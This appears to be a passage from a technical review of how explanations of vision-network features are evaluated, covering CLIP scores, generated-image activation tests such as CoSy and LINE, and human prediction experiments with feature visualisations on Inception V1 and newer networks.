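The way images are displayed affects accuracy at least as much as the reconstructions do. On a set of 200 bird features, accuracy from the most activating images was 67.0% when outlines marked the active regions and 70.6% with a coloured overlay. In another test with 200 features, accuracy was only 63.4% in what seems to be the same overlay condition. Accuracies are therefore comparable only within one set of features, and a gain of a point or two could easily disappear with a different display.

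### What the CLIP score compared

Gu and colleagues argue that the usual scores miss these differences, because the CLIP score hardly changed when they gave GPT-5.6-Terra more evidence. The model wrote a one-sentence description of each of 200 bird features from each of four kinds of evidence. The CLIP score here rates this text by comparing each sentence with the regions of real photographs where the feature was most active. For the other score, overlap, a second model marks where the sentence applies in a photograph. Overlap is the area shared by the marked region and the feature's active region, divided by the total area the two cover.

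The table also shows the evaluator's accuracy on what appear to be the same 200 features, first using the sentences and then using the images they were based on.

| Evidence | CLIP score | Overlap | Accuracy from the sentence | Accuracy from the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating images | 0.204 | 0.240 | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Most activating images and reconstructions | 0.202 | 0.234 | 64.7% | 65.4% |
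| Most and least activating images | 0.202 | 0.248 | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| Most and least activating images and reconstructions | 0.202 | 0.232 | 67.1% | 72.9% |

CLIP scored sentences, so it is fairer to compare its flat scores with the accuracy from the sentences, which rose by at most 4.4 points. Gu and colleagues instead compared them with the large differences in their main test, where the evaluator mostly saw images. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points. The CLIP scores therefore failed to show a difference that is probably real but much smaller than the gap between 62.8% and 74.8%.

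CLIP scores may also reflect the quality of individual sentences even though the average is flat, because higher scores for some features could have cancelled lower scores for others. The published averages can't show whether this happened. Overlap was no better a guide to accuracy, since it was highest for the most accurate set of sentences but lowest for a set that was almost as accurate.

The finding applies only partly to synthesised images. Like the caption tests, the experiment varied the texts while keeping the pictures fixed, so it doesn't show that CLIPScore would fail to separate a good synthesised image of a tiger from a bad one. The finding is more relevant to synthesised images of fine details, such as white tail feathers, because CLIP is weak on fine-grained categories.

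In both cases, the target model affects this CLIP score only by determining which regions CLIP compares with the sentence. If a region contains a white tail on a flying bird, "white tail feathers" and "tail of a bird in flight" can both match it well, although only one describes what the feature responds to.

### Asking the target model with new images

Another approach is to turn the explanation into new images and measure whether the feature responds to them. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) does this with a general three-step test for descriptions of neurons.

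1. Give the description to a text-to-image model and generate a set of images. In the standard set-up this is Stable Diffusion XL, with a prompt that asks for a close-up.
2. Run these images and a control set of real photographs through the target model, and record the neuron's average activation over each image.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

With $a_i$ for the activations on $n$ control photographs and $b_j$ for those on $m$ generated images, the two scores are

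$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{s_a}$$

where $s_a$ is the standard deviation of the control activations. An AUC near 0.5 was a good result for VITAL, because Görgün and colleagues compared its images with the photographs that activate each neuron most. Here the control photographs are ordinary ones, so even an irrelevant description should score about 0.5.

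Using the target model as the judge is safer here than in inversion, because the text-to-image model has no access to the target model's activations or gradients and so cannot search for static that raises the activations. In principle, researchers could test a feature visualisation by having someone describe it and generating new images from the description. Static would fail this test because nobody could describe it well enough to reproduce it. A subtle but genuine visual property might fail too, since Gu and colleagues' evaluator did worse with sentences than with the images those sentences were based on.

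Kopf and colleagues first tested the method on 50 output neurons of each of four ImageNet classifiers, where the class name is the correct description. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49. They then scored three methods that write descriptions for neurons in later hidden layers. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.78 to 0.95 across six networks and INVERT 0.73 to 0.96, while MILAN averaged only 0.44 to 0.65.

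MILAN scores low partly because it often produces descriptions such as "white areas", which text-to-image models have trouble drawing. Kopf and colleagues reply that an explanation should be understandable to people anyway, but "white areas" is understandable, and it may be correct for a neuron in an early layer. All the methods did worse in lower layers, and we can't tell from the scores how much of this comes from poor descriptions and how much from concepts that are hard to draw.

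### The synthetic activation score

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, applied the idea to SAE features in the image encoders of vision-language models. Their synthetic activation score for feature $i$ is its average activation on $N$ images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 makes from the explanation:

$$\text{Score}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_i(x_j)$$

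Here $S_i(x_j)$ is the feature's activation averaged over all positions in image $x_j$. They also compute the AUC against random ImageNet photographs.

They used these scores to compare three ways of explaining a feature. In the first, they gave the language model the photographs that most activate the feature. In the second, called steering, they gave it a blank white image, added the feature's direction to the encoder's activations and asked what the image contained. In the third, they gave it the photographs and also added the direction. As controls, they steered with random directions and with the directions of randomly chosen other features. The results are for 1,000 features of Gemma 3's encoder.

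| Source of the explanation | CLIP score | Synthetic activation score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.186 | 0.353 | 0.691 |
| Most activating photographs | 0.190 | 0.365 | 0.740 |
| Photographs and steering | 0.193 | 0.518 | 0.806 |
| Control: random direction | 0.179 | 0.008 | 0.439 |
| Control: a different feature | 0.161 | 0.008 | 0.448 |

Gu and colleagues' CLIP results lack controls like these, which show what CLIP score a meaningless explanation gets. An explanation from a random direction scored 0.179, only 0.007 below ordinary steering, the weakest real method. The best method scored just 0.007 above ordinary steering, a gap no larger than the one between ordinary steering and the control. But the synthetic activation score separated the controls from every real method by a wide margin.

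The CLIP score has some use, since it ranked the three methods in the same order as the other two scores. On the full set of features for this encoder, the best method's small lead in CLIP score was statistically significant. But the useful range is so narrow that a reader can't tell a good explanation from a worthless one by its score.

The best way to mark the active regions in the photographs also depended on the score. For explanations written from photographs alone, the CLIP score was 0.190 when the inactive patches were hidden and 0.187 with a coloured heatmap. The synthetic activation score was 0.330 with hidden patches and 0.364 with the heatmap. The CLIP score compares the explanation with photographs whose inactive patches are hidden, so it may be biased towards explanations written from the same kind of picture.

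Photographs can also mislead the explanation. For one feature, the most activating photographs led to "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of dense, thin branches with berries and no bird. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which steering most outperformed photographs in overlap. With heatmaps, more than 40% of the explanations from photographs named an animal where steering had described a background. They chose these features because steering did well on them, so the share for all features is presumably lower.

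### Correlated content and labels that are too narrow

A text-to-image model can make the same mistake in the other direction. When asked for a bird, it usually adds a branch, some leaves or the sky. A feature that responds only to branches will then respond to many of the generated images, and "bird" will be accepted as its explanation. The controls don't catch this, because images generated from random explanations rarely contain branches. One remedy is to remove the named concept from an image and see whether the activation falls. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) does this with an image-editing model. If the activation stays the same after the bird is removed, the feature was not responding to the bird.

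Labels can also be too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets, meaning dogs and cats. If a tenth of the control photographs show a pet, generated images of dogs would activate the neuron more strongly than the 90% without a pet and about half of the rest, giving "dog" an AUC of about 0.95. The correct label, "pet", would get the same score. If half of the images generated for "animal" show pets, that label would get only about 0.70. AUC therefore penalises the label that is too broad but not the one that is too narrow.

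Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such metrics by making the correct concept much narrower or much broader and checking whether the score fell. AUC and MAD each failed at least one check. Correlation and overlap were among the few that passed both.

The control photographs may also contain the concept, which lowers the scores of broad features most. If 40% of the control photographs show animals, a neuron that responds equally to all animals can't score much above 0.80, even with the right label. A correct label for a broad feature can therefore score below a label that is too narrow for some other feature. The synthetic activation score avoids control photographs, but its size depends on the scale of the activations. Steering explanations on Gemma 3 scored 0.324 in a middle layer and 1.473 in a later one, but this doesn't mean that the later explanations were four times as good.

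A method can also optimise these scores directly. LINE, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, has a language model propose a label for a neuron, generates images from the label and measures the neuron's average activation on them. The language model uses the result to propose a better label, and the process repeats ten times. Zaigrajew and colleagues then evaluate the best label with CoSy, which also measures activation on generated images. LINE's average AUC was 0.93 to 0.97 across six combinations of network and training data, including 0.94 on DINOv3, where the best rival had 0.76. LINE searches over words instead of pixels, so it can't produce static, but it can still find labels whose generated images happen to contain what the neuron responds to.

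Zaigrajew and colleagues also computed the correlation between a neuron's activation on each image and the image's similarity to the label, as scored by SigLIP, a model related to CLIP. On both networks trained on the scene collection Places365, LINE had the higher AUC, but an older method, Describe-and-Dissect, had the higher correlation (0.064 against 0.051 on one network, and 0.057 against 0.036 on the other). This makes LINE's lead in AUC less convincing on those two networks, but it doesn't establish that the older method's labels are better, because all of these correlations are tiny and SigLIP may share CLIP's weakness on fine details.

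## Whether feature visualisations help people predict a network

The most direct test of whether an image is informative is to show it to people and ask them to predict what the network will do. A language model made the predictions in the sparse-autoencoder work, but in the experiments below, people judged how strongly part of a network would respond to photographs. This is a stricter test than rating how well an image fits a word, because each answer can be checked against the network's recorded activations.

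### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on a network's inner channels. They visualised the channels of Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier, with a method that Chris Olah and two colleagues published in 2017.

In each trial, the participant saw two ordinary photographs, one that activates the channel very strongly and one that activates it very weakly, and had to pick the one with the stronger activation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most trials also showed reference images for the channel, up to nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These were either synthesised images or other photographs.

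| Reference images | Accuracy with synthesised images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

People were close to chance without reference images, so the synthesised images clearly carried information about the channels, though photographs carried more. In the first experiment, people were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Accuracy with synthesised images fell by ten points in the second experiment, which added other channels and included people with no experience of neural networks. Inexperience probably does not explain the fall, because laypeople and experts did about equally well.

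The task was easier than most real uses of a visualisation. Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best possible performance, so they took the two photographs from opposite extremes and told participants after each answer whether it was right. Some participants also said they could rule out a photograph that resembled the weakly activating references without knowing what the channel responds to. Participants could not do this when they saw only one strongly activating image, but photographs still outperformed visualisations by nine points in that condition.

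Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that interpretability is mainly concerned with how networks behave on natural inputs. Their result leaves open whether synthesised images would be more useful for predicting responses to unusual inputs, such as adversarial noise.

The first experiment included nine channels chosen because their visualisations looked easy to interpret. People did only slightly better on these than on randomly chosen channels, and the difference was not significant for synthesised images on their own. With only nine channels, the test could have missed a moderate effect, but visualisations that looked easy to interpret evidently didn't guarantee much better predictions.

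The synthesised images also activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the search at the photographs' activation level, the images showed hardly anything meaningful. Recognisable patterns therefore appeared only at activations far above those the network normally produces.

### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and his colleagues had defended synthesised images by arguing that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. If the photographs that most activate a channel all show dogs' faces, for example, the channel might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. It is hard to tell which from the photographs, because the two nearly always occur together. A synthesised image full of eyes with no faces would suggest that the channel responds to eyes.

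The first task hardly tested this advantage. If the channel responds to eyes but a participant thinks it responds to faces, they will still choose the photograph of the dog. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore asked people to predict the effect of changing an image.

The experimenters took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of Inception V1 and made two copies, each partly covered by a square patch. In one copy, the patch was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. Each of five groups of 50 online participants saw a different kind of aid.

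| Aid or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the key region | 66% to 67% |
| No aid | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy with the main object uncovered | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose patch hides the more uniform area | 63% |

All four aids improved accuracy by about the same amount, six or seven points. Only the group without an aid differed significantly from the others. The two rules need no information about the channel, but gave almost half of that improvement. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants.

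These results don't support the claim that synthesised images are better at revealing causes, but the test was too imprecise to refute it. A patch large enough to cover a dog's eyes will often hide much of its face too, so participants could often choose correctly without knowing whether the eyes or the face mattered. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's fixed size and shape limit how precisely the test can target the cause. A more precise test would use pictures that separate the supposed cause from what usually appears with it, such as dogs with their eyes hidden and eyes without a dog.

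The mixed group, which tested whether synthesised images at least complement photographs, saw five photographs and four synthesised images and did no better than the groups that saw only one kind. Every group saw nine images, so the synthesised images replaced photographs instead of adding to them. The result therefore suggests that four synthesised images helped about as much as four more photographs would have in this task. In Gu and colleagues' sparse-autoencoder tests, adding reconstructions to photographs usually helped the evaluator model, but only slightly.

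Averages could hide channels for which one kind of image is much more helpful. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, nine of the ten participants were right about one channel with photographs, but four were with synthesised images. For another channel, the numbers were reversed. These were the most extreme of 45 channels with ten answers each, so chance probably exaggerated the differences. The results are still a reason to test, for each channel, whether the two kinds of image complement each other.

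The no-aid group also matters for interpreting later studies. People were right 60% of the time without any information about the channel, so an accuracy of 67% is a much smaller gain than it appears to be when compared with 50%. Görgün and colleagues left out such a group when they ran a similar patch test on VITAL's images.

### How the network processes a visualisation

Photographs may be more useful because the network processes synthesised images differently. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on an unmodified Inception V1. They used the 2017 method to make ten visualisations for each of ten class outputs, for which the correct concept is known. Then they ran these images and photographs through the network and compared the activations in every layer.

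Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is high if two images produce large activations in the same places and small ones in the same places. They rescaled it for each layer $l$:

$$s_l = \frac{r_l(\text{visualisation, photograph}) - r_l(\text{different classes})}{r_l(\text{same class}) - r_l(\text{different classes})}$$

The first term compares a visualisation with photographs of its own class, and the other two compare photographs with each other. For example, if the average correlation in some layer is 0.30 between two tiger photographs, 0.20 between a tiger photograph and a pizza photograph, and 0.21 between a tiger visualisation and a tiger photograph, then $s_l$ is 0.1. A score of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other things do.

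The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

The low scores in the earliest layers matter little, since a visualisation can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. The low scores in the middle layers are more troubling, because Olah and his colleagues described some of those layers as responding to parts of objects. If a tiger visualisation showed a tiger's parts as the network normally detects them, it should resemble tiger photographs in those layers. The rise in the last layers is weak evidence for the visualisations because the search optimised the final output.

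The measure compares activations position by position, so an image's layout affects its score. Visualisations often repeat a pattern across the image, which could make them score as less similar to photographs even if they activated the right channels. Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing images would show how much layout matters.

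The check also covered only one network and one method. VITAL might do much better, but that would partly confirm that its optimisation had worked, since it matches the activations of real photographs. A stock photograph of a tiger would also pass, because the network processes it like any other photograph. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for a method's images to be informative.

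They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

### What the highest activation can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues then asked when a visualisation is guaranteed to help someone predict a network. In their theory, a unit is a function $f$ that gives an activation between 0 and 1 for every possible image. They assume a perfect visualisation method, which finds the images with the highest and lowest activations and reports both values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The viewer must predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$ from this information alone.

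One safe strategy is always to guess the value halfway between the two. The error is then never more than $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. The main theorem establishes that no other strategy can guarantee anything better. For any unit $f$ and any prediction rule $D$, there is another unit $f'$ with exactly the same visualisation for which

$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(x)\big| \geq \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

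The proof uses two units that respond to an image with a single pixel, whose brightness ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first unit stays at its lowest activation until brightness reaches 0.5, then rises to its highest at 1. The second rises from its lowest activation at 0 to its highest at 0.5 and stays there. Black produces the lowest activation and white the highest in both units, so their visualisations can be identical. But at a brightness of 0.5, the first unit is at its minimum and the second at its maximum, so making the same prediction for both units must be wrong by at least half the activation range for one of them.

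A second theorem covers an easier task, telling whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. No strategy can guarantee a correct answer on this task either. Both results hold for functions that only rise or only fall, and for neural networks in general, including those that minimise their average error on some set of data.

Feature visualisations can guarantee correct predictions about a network only under strong assumptions. A visualisation completely determines the function a channel computes if that function is constant, or is a straight line with a single number as input. Knowing that the activation changes slowly enough from one image to the next can also help with easier prediction tasks. An unknown channel in a large vision network meets none of these conditions.

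The theorems are worst-case results. They prove that some misleading unit exists, but not that training is likely to produce one, and Geirhos and colleagues consider it an open problem whether ordinary training often does. The image on which the prediction fails need not look like a photograph. The theorems also assume a viewer who knows nothing about how networks usually behave, whereas a researcher knows, for instance, that early layers tend to respond to edges and colours.

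The 82% accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' experiment is therefore compatible with the theory, because people can be right about many real channels even though they can't tell from the visualisation alone when they are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the theory also applies to the photographs that most activate a unit, so it gives no reason to prefer photographs. That preference rests on the experiments with people and, to some extent, on the layer-by-layer check. Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with other methods such as real examples.

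### Larger and newer networks

The experiments from 2020 and 2021 used a single network that was already old. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for nine networks, again with both synthesised images and photographs as aids. People were no better at predicting larger networks or networks trained on more data. The most recent networks seemed less interpretable than older ones.

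Zimmermann and two other colleagues later automated the test. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* recounts that they replaced the human answers with a measure of perceptual similarity between images, and that the results correlated with those from people. Most of the differences between networks came from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret. Automation makes it possible to test far more units, but a flaw in the original task can carry over.

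*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, from May 2026, found such a flaw. The researchers repeated the task for two of the nine networks, keeping the weakly activating references but replacing the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the activation ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. If the task had required people to understand what activates the unit, their accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

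| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy with uninformative strong references |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% |

For ResNet-50 in particular, people could often find the answer by elimination, as some of Borowski and colleagues' participants had reported. The researchers subtract the second figure from the first and conclude that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable, which reverses the original ranking.

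The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points and ViT-B/32 gained about 26 of a possible 46, which is about 57% of the possible gain for both. The control is good evidence that raw accuracies aren't comparable across networks, but weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so no one image can explain it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO's images on three networks, with a control group that saw no visualisations. It suggests repeating such tests with meaningful directions instead of single neurons. The main study in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* similarly tests sparse-autoencoder features in six vision transformers, including DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP.

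Participants saw a MACO image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps that marked the active regions. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on the share $p$ of the photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the one at the click. With $p_\mu$ for the share of pixels below the average heatmap value,

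$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a region of average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the most active region scores close to 1. If 80% of the pixels have below-average activation, a click on a pixel more active than 90% of all pixels scores 0.75. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, although random clicks would average 0.35 in this example.

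The median score was 0.86 for ViT-B, a transformer trained on labelled images. It was about 0.80 for CLIP and DINOv3 and 0.71 for SigLIP and DINOv2. ImageNet accuracy did not predict these scores. People found features easier to locate if their activity was concentrated in a small part of the image, which may explain why DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, scored higher than DINOv2.

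The study extends tests of human prediction to current networks, but it can't show whether the synthesised images help people predict. Every participant saw the MACO image together with photographs and heatmaps, and the heatmaps alone may have been enough to locate many features. The main comparison also lacks a group that clicked without seeing any explanation. Such a group might do quite well by clicking on the main object, a strategy like the one that scored 63% in the patch experiment. That strategy could favour ViT-B if its features more often correspond to the labelled object.

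Participants also rated their confidence when they described features in words. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average of 3.68 out of 5, although these were the hardest to locate and people agreed least about what they showed. An explanation can therefore seem clear to people without helping them predict the network, which is a reason for caution about studies that only ask people to rate synthesised images.

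### The missing comparison with CLIPScore and accuracy

Borowski, Zimmermann, Geirhos and their colleagues don't report CLIPScore or classifier accuracy for their synthesised images, so their experiments don't measure how those scores correlate with people's ability to predict a network. The first two groups had a practical reason, since they visualised hidden channels, which have no names to score the images against. The first study also appeared before CLIP. Geirhos and colleagues visualised named classes, but didn't ask people to predict anything from the images.

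Geirhos and colleagues compared human predictions with a different measure, how sharply the search changes direction from one step to the next. They chose it because their theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and they started the searches from photographs that strongly activate a unit. Across 84 units of Inception V1, smaller turns at the start went with better human predictions (rank correlation −0.36). How far the whole search strayed from a straight line had almost no correlation with human predictions (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

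*Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports the closest result involving CLIP. For each feature, the researchers used CLIP to compare people's descriptions with the most active regions of nine photographs. Networks with higher CLIP scores also had features that people located more accurately, with a correlation of 0.84. But the correlation is across only six networks, and CLIP scored written descriptions instead of synthesised images. The relationship may also be much weaker for single features, because the paper shows some that people located well but described poorly, and the reverse.

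VITAL's evaluation includes both kinds of measurement for class visualisations. The table shows Görgün and colleagues' scores for images made on ResNet50 alongside their patch test results.

| Method | Target model's accuracy | CLIP zero-shot accuracy | People's accuracy in the patch test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.30% | 6.73% | 90.48% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% | 92.86% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.90% | 100% |
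| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% | 100% |

Methods with higher CLIP accuracy never did worse in the patch test, so the scores may contain some information about usefulness. The evidence is limited, because the best and worst human results differ by only four answers out of 42. The target model's own accuracy, a much weaker check, fits the human results just as well.

A proper test would need many more classes, harder questions and a group without any aid. Researchers could then compute CLIPScore and classifier accuracy for each image and check whether the higher-scoring images improve people's predictions more. They would have to compare several images of the same class, including a stock photograph, because some classes are easier to predict whatever the image.
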